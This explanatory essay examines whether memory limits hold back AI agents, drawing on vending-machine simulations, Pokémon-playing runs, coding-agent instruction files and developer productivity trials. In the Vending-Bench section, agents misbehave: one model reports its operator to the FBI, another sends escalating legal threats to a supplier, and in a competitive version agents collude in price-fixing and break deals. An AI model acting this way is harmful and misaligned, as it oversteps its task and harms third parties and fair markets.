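In a Big Technology Podcast interview published on December 18, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "right now, memory is still very crude, very early" (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*; quoted in The Independent). He contrasted this with an assistant that would remember every word its user had ever said and every document they had written, which no human assistant can do. He said OpenAI hoped to reach that point in 2026.

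Altman was describing a product that already drew on all of a user's past chats, so he didn't think the missing piece had arrived. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT anyway. This is evidence against the idea that an assistant has almost no value until its memory is good, though it doesn't show how much value a better memory would add. Altman also had a product to promote, and calling today's memory crude makes the next version sound more important.

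The June 2026 release came after the interview and addresses part of the criticism, but in OpenAI's own tests it still fails on a sixth to more than a quarter of the questions. It is also aimed at remembering the user. Even the "infinite, perfect memory" Altman described would be a better record of someone's life, and that alone would not give Patel what he wanted, an editor that improves. He published his complaint two months after ChatGPT gained access to past chats, though the tools he had built may not have used that feature.

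Altman also told Kantrowitz in the interview that "the main thing consumers want right now is not more IQ," but that businesses still did want more. If so, memory could have been the main thing missing for someone planning a holiday, while companies trying to automate whole jobs also needed more intelligent models. Models have improved a great deal since December 2025, so his point about businesses may be less true now.

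## Agents that run a shop or play a game for weeks

When a personal assistant misses a relevant fact, people outside the company that built it can rarely see why. A simulated vending machine business and live streams of Claude and Gemini playing Pokémon provide fuller records. In both, the developers gave the agents somewhere to keep notes, and researchers or viewers could see what the agents wrote and what they did next.

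### A vending machine and three stores

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman has speculated that the missing piece in today's models is long-term coherence, the ability to carry out a task over a long period. At Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson (2025) designed *Vending-Bench* to test this ability. They chose a job in which every step is simple, so that the difficulty would come mainly from its length.

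The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It looks for suppliers, emails them orders, sets prices and collects the takings. A second agent follows its instructions for physical jobs such as stocking the machine. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather and the day of the week. A run lasts 2,000 messages unless the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs use about 25 million tokens.

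The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of this history. To make up for that, it has a scratchpad for free text, a key-value store that files each item under an exact name, and a vector database that it can search by meaning. None of them has a set size limit. The score is the agent's net worth at the end:

net worth = cash in hand + cash in the machine + unsold stock at wholesale prices

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person did the job for five hours through a similar text interface.

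| Who ran the machine | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Day sales stopped (average) | Day the window filled (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human, one run | $844 | $844 | Still selling at the end, day 67 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
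| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Results varied greatly between runs of the same model. Sonnet had by far the best average, but it made money in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in one. The person did better than every model's worst run, but made only one attempt, so we can't tell how much people's results vary.

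Use of the memory stores doesn't explain who did well. Sonnet wrote a long summary on the scratchpad every day and never read one back, although writing them may have helped it reason. The human participant used the same scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers. Haiku used the scratchpad about as heavily as Sonnet but lost a quarter of its starting money on average.

### Did the agents fail because they forgot?

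If forgetting caused the failures, a larger context window should have helped. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with larger windows. The agent with the smallest window also didn't compensate by using its memory tools noticeably more than the others did. The test covered one weak model with five runs per setting, so the order of the three results could be chance, but they don't support the idea that the agent needed a larger window.

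Backlund and Petersson also compared the day sales stopped with the day the context window filled. If long inputs caused the collapses, models whose windows filled later should have kept selling longer. The correlation was only 0.167 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), and they conclude that memory limits do not cause the breakdowns.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from only nine averages, and it rises to 0.81 when Gemini 2.0 Pro is left out. Even a high correlation wouldn't prove much, because a model that sends few messages per simulated day will tend to reach both points late.

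The individual rows are more informative. An agent loses old text only once its context window is full, and it may not need that text until weeks later, so Sonnet's 51 further days of sales are compatible with forgetting. But Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro usually stopped selling before their windows had lost any text.

The transcripts are even better evidence, because most of the failures began the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the second agent to fill the machine. The goods weren't due until later that day, so the second agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for bigger explanations. One Sonnet run declared the business closed, saw that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Haiku accused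 a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second.

The agents had the delivery email and misread it. Someone who thinks memory is the missing piece could still call this a failure to learn on the job, since a human clerk would make the mistake once and then know to wait for the arrival notice. An agent could have written down that rule, but only after working out what had gone wrong. If it had blamed a dishonest supplier, it would have stored the wrong lesson, and a better memory would have kept that lesson longer. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash did recover after hundreds of messages, when it reread an email and noticed that the email had arrived after it tried to fill the machine.

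### Results from Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs made the test harder in Vending-Bench 2, also from 2025. Agents now run the business for a full simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money in the account at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, far more than the best models make. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes a changed memory setup, with a window of 69,000 tokens that the harness trims automatically and tools for notes and reminders.

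The newest results come from a competitive version, the Arena, in which each agent has its own vending machine and can email its rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports an August contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. That is about 18 percent of the human estimate, though that estimate assumes no competitors.

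Comparing Opus 5's $11,182 with Sonnet's $2,218 doesn't show whether agents improved because of better models or better memory, because Andon Labs changed the models, the context window, the planning tools, the length of the run and the task itself between 2025 and 2026. The gap between Sonnet and Haiku is more useful, because both had the same memory stores and the same context window. It shows that a better model can make a very large difference when memory stays fixed.

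The final balance also depends on things that have little to do with either. In the August contest, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs and still underperformed. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a similar test, points out that it is hard to tell from final outcomes alone why an agent succeeded or failed.

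### How the Pokémon agents kept notes

In the original Pokémon games, Red and Blue, a player explores towns and caves, trains creatures to fight, and collects eight badges. The last major obstacle before the final battles is Victory Road, a cave where the player pushes boulders onto switches. David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts at Red in early 2025. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, soon began streaming Gemini's attempts at Blue.

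Claude kept its own notes in a knowledge base, which *Claude Plays Pokemon*, an account of how the agent works, describes as its long-term memory. The account quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude is instructed to use the knowledge base and not to trust its own knowledge of the game. This matters because the models have read many Pokémon walkthroughs, some of which describe other versions.

Zhang's harness divided the work differently, as *Gemini 2.5* explains. Every 100 turns, a summary replaced the record of recent actions, and every 1,000 turns the agent compressed the summaries further. The agent also kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini looked for mistakes. But the harness itself drew the map, recording the type of each tile Gemini explored from the game's data and counting the visits.

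### False notes and deleted notes

Claude had trouble in Mt. Moon, a cave near the start of the game. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* describes a run in which Claude deliberately let all its creatures faint, which returns the player to a Pokémon Center. Claude took this to mean that it had made it through the cave, and it deleted all its notes on Mt. Moon, which the knowledge base had stored without a problem until then.

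Gemini's best-known mistake began in its training. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in return for a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes he wants tea, which doesn't exist in Blue, but Gemini spent many hours looking for it. Google calls the worst cases of this kind "context poisoning", in which false information gets into several parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. The agent then reads the mistake as fact at each step, and undoing it can take a very long time. The second copy of Gemini, which was supposed to catch mistakes, sometimes caused these fixations.

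For the next run, Zhang told Gemini to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This helped Gemini avoid several false beliefs, but Google thinks it may also have deprived it of useful knowledge at a few critical points. Telling Claude to trust its notes has a similar trade-off, since the rule helps only while the notes are right. *On getting unstuck* reports that when Claude Opus 4.7 was asked about its failures, its diagnosis was that it would write down a false belief and then act as though it were true.

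These cases show that an agent with a memory store also needs the judgment to use it. The agent has to decide what to write, whether to believe an old note when the screen seems to contradict it, and when a note is no longer needed. More storage would not have stopped Claude from deleting good notes about Mt. Moon or Gemini from keeping a bad goal about tea.

One could object that human memory does some of this automatically, so an agent that has to manage its own files doesn't yet have what people mean by memory. On that view, the Pokémon agents didn't test whether memory is the missing piece. But if judgment about notes improves whenever companies release better general models, that judgment looks more like part of general ability than a separate component somebody still has to invent.

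### What newer models did with similar tools

Claude's Pokémon runs suggest that newer models make better use of their notes. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, which Julian Bradshaw edited and a friend of his wrote in December 2025, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took notes diligently but rarely seemed to read them. Opus 4.5 read and followed its notes, so once it had written down how to do something, it could usually do it again. When it had to go back for an item it had walked past earlier, it used its notes to get there quickly.

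Better reading also made false notes more dangerous. A single wrong assumption in a note could stall Opus 4.5 for days. It took about 50,000 steps (each a round of reasoning followed by an action) in one office building because it treated objects on the floor as worthless, when the key it needed was on the floor. In a later building it took another 112,000 steps, partly because it kept writing mistakes in its notes.

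*A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a May 2026 sequel by the same pair, follows the next two models. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, while the stretches described for Opus 4.5 add up to roughly 200,000 steps before the same point. The comparison isn't exact because Hershey changed the harness fairly often, but the sequel describes no new memory system that would explain a nearly sevenfold drop.

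Then Opus 4.6 got stuck in Victory Road for months because it didn't recognize the switches. A viewer recalled that the model had once written a note on what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until the model deleted it while tidying its files. Opus 4.7 could see the switches, and finished the game in May 2026. It also had a new tool for saving screenshots, and Hershey had removed an earlier limit on its note files. The sequel credits better vision and doesn't treat the screenshots as decisive. It describes Opus 4.7 as otherwise only somewhat smarter than the models before it.

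Pokémon is therefore a real example of one missing ability blocking a result, but in Victory Road that ability was mainly vision. The viewer who described the lost note would instead blame reasoning, and partly visual memory, because Opus 4.6 could sometimes see that the tile looked unusual but dismissed it as decoration.

Zhang gives a cleaner comparison in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, where he raced the two models on the Gemini Plays Pokémon harness in a longer game, Pokémon Crystal. Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and finished the game, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won four, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. Both models had the same memory tools, so the tools could not have caused that difference, though the newer model may have used them better.

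The opposite test, adding memory to the same models, had a smaller effect. *Research Notes* describes runs of Pokémon Red in which Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 could attach permanent labels to places on the map. It calls the benefits "immediate but marginal". For instance, a model no longer forgot that it had already seen the Pokémon Center and gotten lost trying to walk in the door.

### The map that the harness drew

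The automatic map is the best evidence that a memory aid can help a great deal. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon* compares a Gemini run of about 68,000 actions with a Claude run of about 215,000, and attributes much of Gemini's advantage to its map and more detailed text labels. In late 2025, GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal in 9,454 steps with a map that filled in as it explored. Opus 4.5, which had no such map, had used almost 49,000 steps by then and was still stuck partway through Pokémon Red, a shorter game.

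Some of that benefit came from helping models that couldn't read the screen well. But the map also avoided every problem with Claude's notes, because the harness determined what to record, took it from the game's own data, and never deleted it by mistake. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang defends the map by arguing that people build mental maps as they play, which models couldn't yet do on their own.

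Ordinary work produces some records of this kind. The billing firm's software could automatically log every invoice it sends and every rejection it receives, so the agent would never have to decide whether to save them. But software can't log the real reason Harlow's bookkeeper is annoyed, which the agent has to infer and may get wrong.

### An agent that organizes its own memory

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, November 2026) tries to combine the two approaches. In its system, SoMem, the harness keeps every conversation in files that the agent can't change. The agent writes its own notes as linked documents about people, projects or anything else it judges useful, and regroups them as it learns more. Each statement carries a date and a reference to its source conversation. The most important facts go into a short file that the agent sees before every question.

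Whenever the agent edits its documents, the harness checks that the originals are intact and that every reference points to something that exists. If an edit fails either check, the harness keeps the previous version. Otherwise it rebuilds a timeline, an index of links and a list of recent notes, so the agent doesn't have to update the same fact in several places. To answer a question, the agent searches and reads these files in any order.

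Fu and colleagues compared SoMem with six other memory systems and with a model that read the whole history. In every case, GPT-6 Luna wrote the memories and answered the questions with extended reasoning switched off.

| Test | SoMem | Best other memory system | Whole history in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 89.0 | 86.3 | 84.2 |
| BEAM, 100K version | 54.0 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| LongMemEval, standard version | 76.5 | 74.5 | 65.8 |

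So the agent could organize its own memory at least as well as systems with fixed rules, though its leads over them were small. Other models could also use its notes. Fu and colleagues had three models each write memories of the LoCoMo conversations, then had four models answer questions from each set. All twelve combinations scored between 90 and 93 percent.

The original conversations mattered more than the agent's notes about them. With GPT-6 Luna on LoCoMo, accuracy was 89.0 percent when the agent could read both, 86.0 percent with only the originals, and 80.3 percent with only the notes. These results may exaggerate the difference, because the agent wrote its notes for a setup in which it could also read the originals, and it might have written fuller notes otherwise.

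SoMem fell furthest behind the full history on LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, where the agent had to judge which note to rely on. It answered 78 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 92 percent for GPT-6 Luna with the whole history. But with DeepSeek V4 Flash writing the notes and answering, SoMem reached 91 percent on these questions, and its overall score rose from 76.5 to 90.2. Some other settings also differed between the two runs, but the overall gain of nearly 14 points is much larger than SoMem's 2-point lead over the next best memory system.

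Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the harness can't guarantee that notes are correct or complete. It checks that a note's reference leads to a real conversation, but not that the conversation supports the note. A note that the guard wants tea would pass even if, in the conversation it cites, he had only said he was thirsty. The conversation is kept, so an agent could follow the reference and find the error. The three tests consist of questions about past conversations, so they don't show whether an agent would check its notes this way in the middle of weeks of work.

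## Coding agents and the files they read at the start

An agent that plays Pokémon or runs a vending machine has to write down almost everything it will need later. A coding agent has less to write down, because the code it produces stays in the project's files when the session ends. Agents have also advanced further in programming than in any other office work. By February 2026, Claude Code was producing about 4 percent of all commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, according to METR (2026). In the same month, Dario Amodei told Patel that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code. He distinguished this from automating the job, which also includes setting up systems, testing features and writing memos.

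Agents got this far without any model's weights changing in response to the project it was working on. Developers released better models every few months, but each new model, like the last, started with no knowledge of the project. Perhaps learning on the job matters less than people who call memory the missing piece assume. Or programmers may have already supplied the memory, without meaning to, by keeping their work in files that an agent can search.

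### One session, from the instruction file to the notes

Suppose the billing firm's programmer asks a coding agent to make the invoicing software reject any invoice to Harlow without an order number. The harness first loads an instruction file, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, from the project's main folder. Developers write this file themselves or have an agent draft it. It typically explains how to run the tests, which tools to use and which conventions to follow. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 public projects have one. Across the 12 projects in the study, the instruction file averaged 641 words and the project averaged 3,337 files, so the agent still has to find most of what it needs.

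A coding agent usually searches with grep, a program that finds exact text. It might search for "order_number", open the files that contain it, and follow one function to the next. Exact search works better in code than in a mailbox because code normally has to name whatever it uses. The agent then edits a file, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. On the tasks that Gloaguen and colleagues set, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 took about 41 steps on average and Codex with GPT-5.2 took about 12.

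On a longer job the context window fills and the harness compacts the history into a summary. Gloaguen and colleagues set one agent, Qwen Code, to do this at about 154,000 tokens, or 60 percent of its 256,000-token window. Compaction does less harm here than it would to the billing agent, since the edited files are still on disk and the agent can open them again. The summary can still lose anything that never reached a file, such as an approach that failed or the reason for an odd-looking line, as happened with Patel's lost optimization.

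Before the session ends, the agent may save a note that the invoice tests need a sample database. Even if it saves nothing, the new check and its test are now part of the project, and the agent can find them in a session next month by searching for the order number.

### Patel and Amodei on the codebase

When Patel repeated his complaint that models don't improve on the job, Amodei offered coding agents as a counterexample. He didn't think people would blame these agents' remaining limits on a lack of on-the-job learning. When he looked at complaints about Claude Code, unfamiliarity with the code was "not high up on the list".

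Patel replied that coding agents improved so quickly because programming has "an external scaffold of memory" in the codebase, which few other jobs have. Amodei thought this only showed that a model can learn a job by reading.

They agree that the agent needs the information and that the code supplies much of it, but they differ on what this implies for other work. If Patel is right, the success of coding agents is not evidence against the argument that memory is the missing piece, because these agents had a memory from the start.

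Complaints are a weak test of Amodei's claim. A developer whose agent breaks an unwritten rule may call the agent careless, when the problem is that nobody told it the rule. Amodei also runs the company that sells Claude Code, and customers who gave up on the product no longer complain to the company.

Patel's claim also needs qualifying, because large codebases don't fit in a context window. At roughly ten tokens a line, a project of 1.1 million lines is about 11 million tokens, ten times what the flagship models accept. The agent therefore depends on search, as the memory systems in earlier sections did. Code also records what a program does better than why it does it, and newcomers often don't know the reasons.

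### Is code just easier to check?

A rival explanation for the success of coding agents has little to do with memory. A computer can check a program by running tests on it, so a developer can train a model on a vast number of programming problems by rewarding the attempts that work. Amodei told Patel that he was very confident about tasks of this kind and expected AI to program from start to finish within one or two years. He was a little less sure about work that is hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars, though he said that skills already carry over from one kind to the other.

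Checks also help during the work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that models often had trouble telling whether their solution was correct when they had no unit tests or other easy way to check it.

The timing of the improvement since 2023 supports this explanation. Codebases worked just as well as memory when Auto-GPT was struggling to finish tasks, so they can't explain the improvement. Results in mathematics also support it. Competition problems have checkable answers and require no local knowledge, and GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' evaluation while scoring zero for memory.

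But a codebase could still have been necessary. Training on tests might produce an excellent programmer who would be useless in a firm that never wrote down its rules. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because a test suite is part of the codebase and both records past mistakes and checks new work. When a programmer fixes a bug and adds a test for it, that test will fail if a later agent repeats the mistake.

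### What familiarity with a project is worth

If the code recorded everything that mattered, a competent stranger would soon work about as well as someone who knew the project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from METR, compares outside contractors with a project's maintainers. The researchers took five issues (bugs to fix or changes to make) from one of METR's projects and split one of them in two. They recorded how long the maintainers took and gave some of the same work to the contractors. Maintainers then graded the results, giving 1 to a change that could be merged as it was and 0 to one that needed a fundamental rewrite.

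| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Best model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a plotting step that crashed | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Change how a calculation weights its data | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 0 |
| One part of the issue that METR split | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 0.02 |

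The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, so in early 2025 a model on a real project performed like a capable person who was new to it. The maintainers' times predicted the models' success poorly. For example, a maintainer wrote the comments in less than five minutes, but the models failed to do so in about 30 attempts.

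This is some of the best evidence that memory is the missing piece. If memory could give a newcomer a maintainer's knowledge of the codebase, an hour and a half of work would shrink to five minutes. But only four issues have times for both contractors and maintainers, and part of the contractors' delay came from unfamiliar tools. One had to ask what DVC (a program for tracking data files) was. The models already knew the tools and techniques, but they seemed to lack a grasp of the larger context of the codebase.

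### The 2025 trial

Patel answered Amodei's account of happy users with METR's best-known result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. For nearly all of the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Those who could mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

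effect = (average time with AI allowed / average time without it) − 1

The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, after adjustment for task difficulty. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent longer, so the slowdown may have been slight. They had expected to take 24 percent less time, and afterwards they still believed they had taken 20 percent less. Their mistaken belief is the more solid finding, and it is a reason to be careful with what users report, including the complaints that Amodei relies on.

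Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, one of which was unwritten knowledge. One developer said the AI behaved like a new contributor and "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits." Another knew that a strange line had to stay because older data depended on it. This information wasn't available to the model, and the developer found such things very hard to explain to it.

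Another likely cause was how well the developers knew their projects. The slowdown was larger on tasks they had done before and could finish without looking anything up. The AI's limited memory explains only part of this. A maintainer who can fix something in five minutes has little to gain even from an assistant with a perfect memory, because explaining the task and checking the answer may take longer than doing it. On unfamiliar work, the same developers found AI very helpful. One learned from Cursor about a helper function in his own project that he hadn't known existed.

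The other three causes were overconfidence in AI, the size and complexity of the projects, and unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions. The trial supports the view that missing knowledge mattered, but it was too small to measure how much each cause contributed.

### From slower to faster

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took 18 percent less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less time, and their interval also included zero.

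These figures are probably too low. As Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), many developers stayed out of the trial because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably kept others away. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours alone and 2 with AI, the kind that would have shown the largest gain.

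Self-reported speed-ups since then are much higher. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they might otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard that takes an hour with AI instead of a week. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, but METR suspects that such self-reports are too high. Amodei gave a lower estimate in February 2026, a total speed-up of 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier.

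In the newest comparison, a November pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models have been improving rapidly at the tasks AI research involves.

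One would expect the effect to be largest at AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal information to judge how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Outsiders can't check its conclusions well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

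So the slowdown found in early 2025 is out of date. AI now very likely speeds up experienced programmers, though nobody has measured well by how much. The improvement came even though the models had no way to learn a project over months. Better models explain at least part of it, as the November pilot shows. But instruction files were spreading over the same period, after developers agreed on a standard format in August 2025, and the trials can't show whether the files contributed.

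### When review takes longer

Faster coding has not brought an equal rise in finished software, and memory may be only a small part of the reason. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analyzed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but output rose by less. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which another programmer checks a change before it is added to the codebase. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

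Suppose a new feature takes ten hours: four to write, two to review and four for everything else. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour but review grows to three, the feature takes eight hours. The firm produces only 25 percent more, even though writing is four times as fast.

Better memory might shorten those reviews if reviewers spend their time pointing out rules the agent should have known. It would help much less if they are looking for ordinary mistakes or just have more code to read. Chen and Stratton's results show that review is a bottleneck, but not which of these is the cause.

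### Testing the instruction file

Gloaguen and colleagues tested what instruction files contribute by running four coding agents with and without them. They used 138 tasks from the 12 projects, whose developers had all written such files, and 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an older benchmark based on popular projects without instruction files. The agents worked with no file, with one that an agent had written, or, where it existed, with the developers' own. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed every test.

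| File | Tasks | Change in success | Chance of so large a difference if the file had no effect | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by an agent | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 87% | +20% |
| Written by an agent | The 12 projects | −2% | 37% | +23% |
| Written by developers | The 12 projects | +2.4% | 21% | +19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the agents' own. The rise in cost is clear. The text of the file accounts for little of it, since 641 words come to less than a thousand tokens. Most of it comes from the agents running more tests, searching more and opening more files after reading the file. GPT-5.2 also used about 20 percent more reasoning tokens with a developer's file than with none.

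The agents did follow their instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Descriptions of how the project was organized didn't help, although companies that make agents recommend them. Agents with an instruction file took at least as many steps to reach the first file that needed changing as agents without one. GPT-5.1 mini took more, partly because it searched for the instruction file and reread it when the text was already in its context window.

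Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller test with newer models, using Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Some runs had no file, some had the whole file in view throughout, and some had a set of reference pages that the agent could open as needed. Claude Code solved 53 percent of tasks with no file and 56 percent with either the file or the pages. Codex solved 59 percent with no file, 57 percent with the file and 53 percent with the pages. With only 17 tasks, the study would have missed a true difference of 30 percentage points almost half the time, so these figures add little on their own.

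Khatri's analysis of the near misses is more useful. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but wrote code that waited for a failure and then retried. In another, it built a whole optimization but introduced a bug. None of the near misses was caused by a missing fact that the instruction file could have supplied. When Khatri reran the two that seemed most like matters of convention, the file never turned a failure into a success. The agents had enough information about the project but weren't yet good enough programmers, which is better evidence for Amodei's view than a list of complaints.

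Patel's view would also predict this. If the codebase is already a memory, a summary of it adds little. The instruction files made no clear difference even after Gloaguen and colleagues deleted each project's change history, where programmers often record their reasons.

Both studies probably understate the value of knowing a project well. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each request as a detailed specification because some of the originals were vague or blank. A maintainer would fill such gaps from experience. The tests also check only whether the code works, so they may pass code that breaks the project's conventions. In early trials on projects from METR's 2025 study, agents often got the main function right but left out documentation and tests or ignored the style rules. A reviewer would send that work back, and an instruction file might prevent those mistakes. All the tasks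 in both studies were in Python, which models know well from training. Files might matter more for a rare language or a firm's private tools.

### Which notes are worth adding

A note helps most when the agent would otherwise learn the fact slowly or not at all. The instruction file for opshin, a compiler that is one of Khatri's projects, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.7 times per task. With the file, it ran the suite 2.4 times per task and finished in 34 minutes instead of 45. It solved no more tasks, and with only five tasks the time saved could be due to chance, though fewer wasted test runs could plausibly explain it. Khatri also cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which instruction files made Codex faster and its output shorter.

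A project with fast tests needed no comparable warning, and Claude Code took 82 seconds longer there with the file than without it. Every instruction in such a file applies to every task, relevant or not. A rule to run all the tests after each edit makes sense for the billing software's tax calculations but wastes time when the agent is correcting a spelling mistake. Because agents follow these rules fairly faithfully, a page of seemingly harmless advice can raise the cost by a fifth.

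Gloaguen and colleagues therefore advise developers to include only specific requirements, such as an unusual convention, and leave out anything the project's ordinary documentation already covers. For the billing software, "Harlow's old invoices have no order numbers, so don't apply the check to them" would belong in the file. It is short, an agent can't infer it from the code, and breaking it would cause problems that the tests might not catch. The file doesn't need a list of the project's folders, because the agent can get one in a single step. The *MemoSync* experiment fits this advice, because the developers in it gained most when they confirmed each note and marked where it applied.

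Khatri notes that nobody has yet tested files containing only facts that an agent provably couldn't work out for itself. Such files might do much better than the general advice in these studies, but someone would have to know which facts to include and put into words the kind of unwritten knowledge that a developer in METR's trial found hard to explain. An agent might build up the right file over time by adding a line each time a developer corrected it. Neither study tested this, because the file stayed the same from one task to the next.

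## Company agents that keep lessons between jobs

Anthropic now sells companies a memory feature that stores lessons in files agents edit themselves, unlike the fixed instruction files in those coding tests. The feature is part of Claude Managed Agents, a service for companies that don't want to build their own harness, and has been in public testing since April 2026. Two customers report gains that look like the jump we would expect if memory were the missing piece. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, says that its agents make 97 percent fewer errors on the first attempt. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, found that its agents completed about six times as many tasks.

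### A folder that many agents share

Suppose the billing firm now runs twenty agents at once. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes how they could share what they learn. A developer creates a memory store, a collection of text documents, and attaches it to each session at the start. The agent sees the store as an ordinary folder, and the harness adds a short note to the agent's instructions about where the folder is and what it holds. The agent searches and edits the documents with the same tools it uses for any other file. When Harlow rejects an invoice, the agent handling it can add a line about order numbers to the file on Harlow, and the other nineteen can read it.

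A session can use up to eight stores, each either read-only or editable. The firm might give every agent a read-only store of tax rules and an editable store of client notes. The system rejects any change to a read-only store, so the protection doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. An edit can also include a fingerprint of the text the agent last read. If another agent has changed the note since then, the fingerprints don't match and the edit fails, which prevents one agent from silently erasing another's work.

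Every change creates a new version of the note, with a record of the session that made it. A manager can trace a strange rule about Harlow to the conversation where it began and restore the earlier text. Anthropic may delete old versions after 30 days, but it always keeps the recent versions of a note still in use. A store holds at most 10,000 notes. Once it is full, agents can't add more until somebody removes some.

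### What happens during a dream

Anthropic's memory consolidation process, called Dreaming, tidies a shared memory store between sessions. Anthropic announced it on May 6, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). A month later, OpenAI used the same name for its overhaul of ChatGPT's memory.

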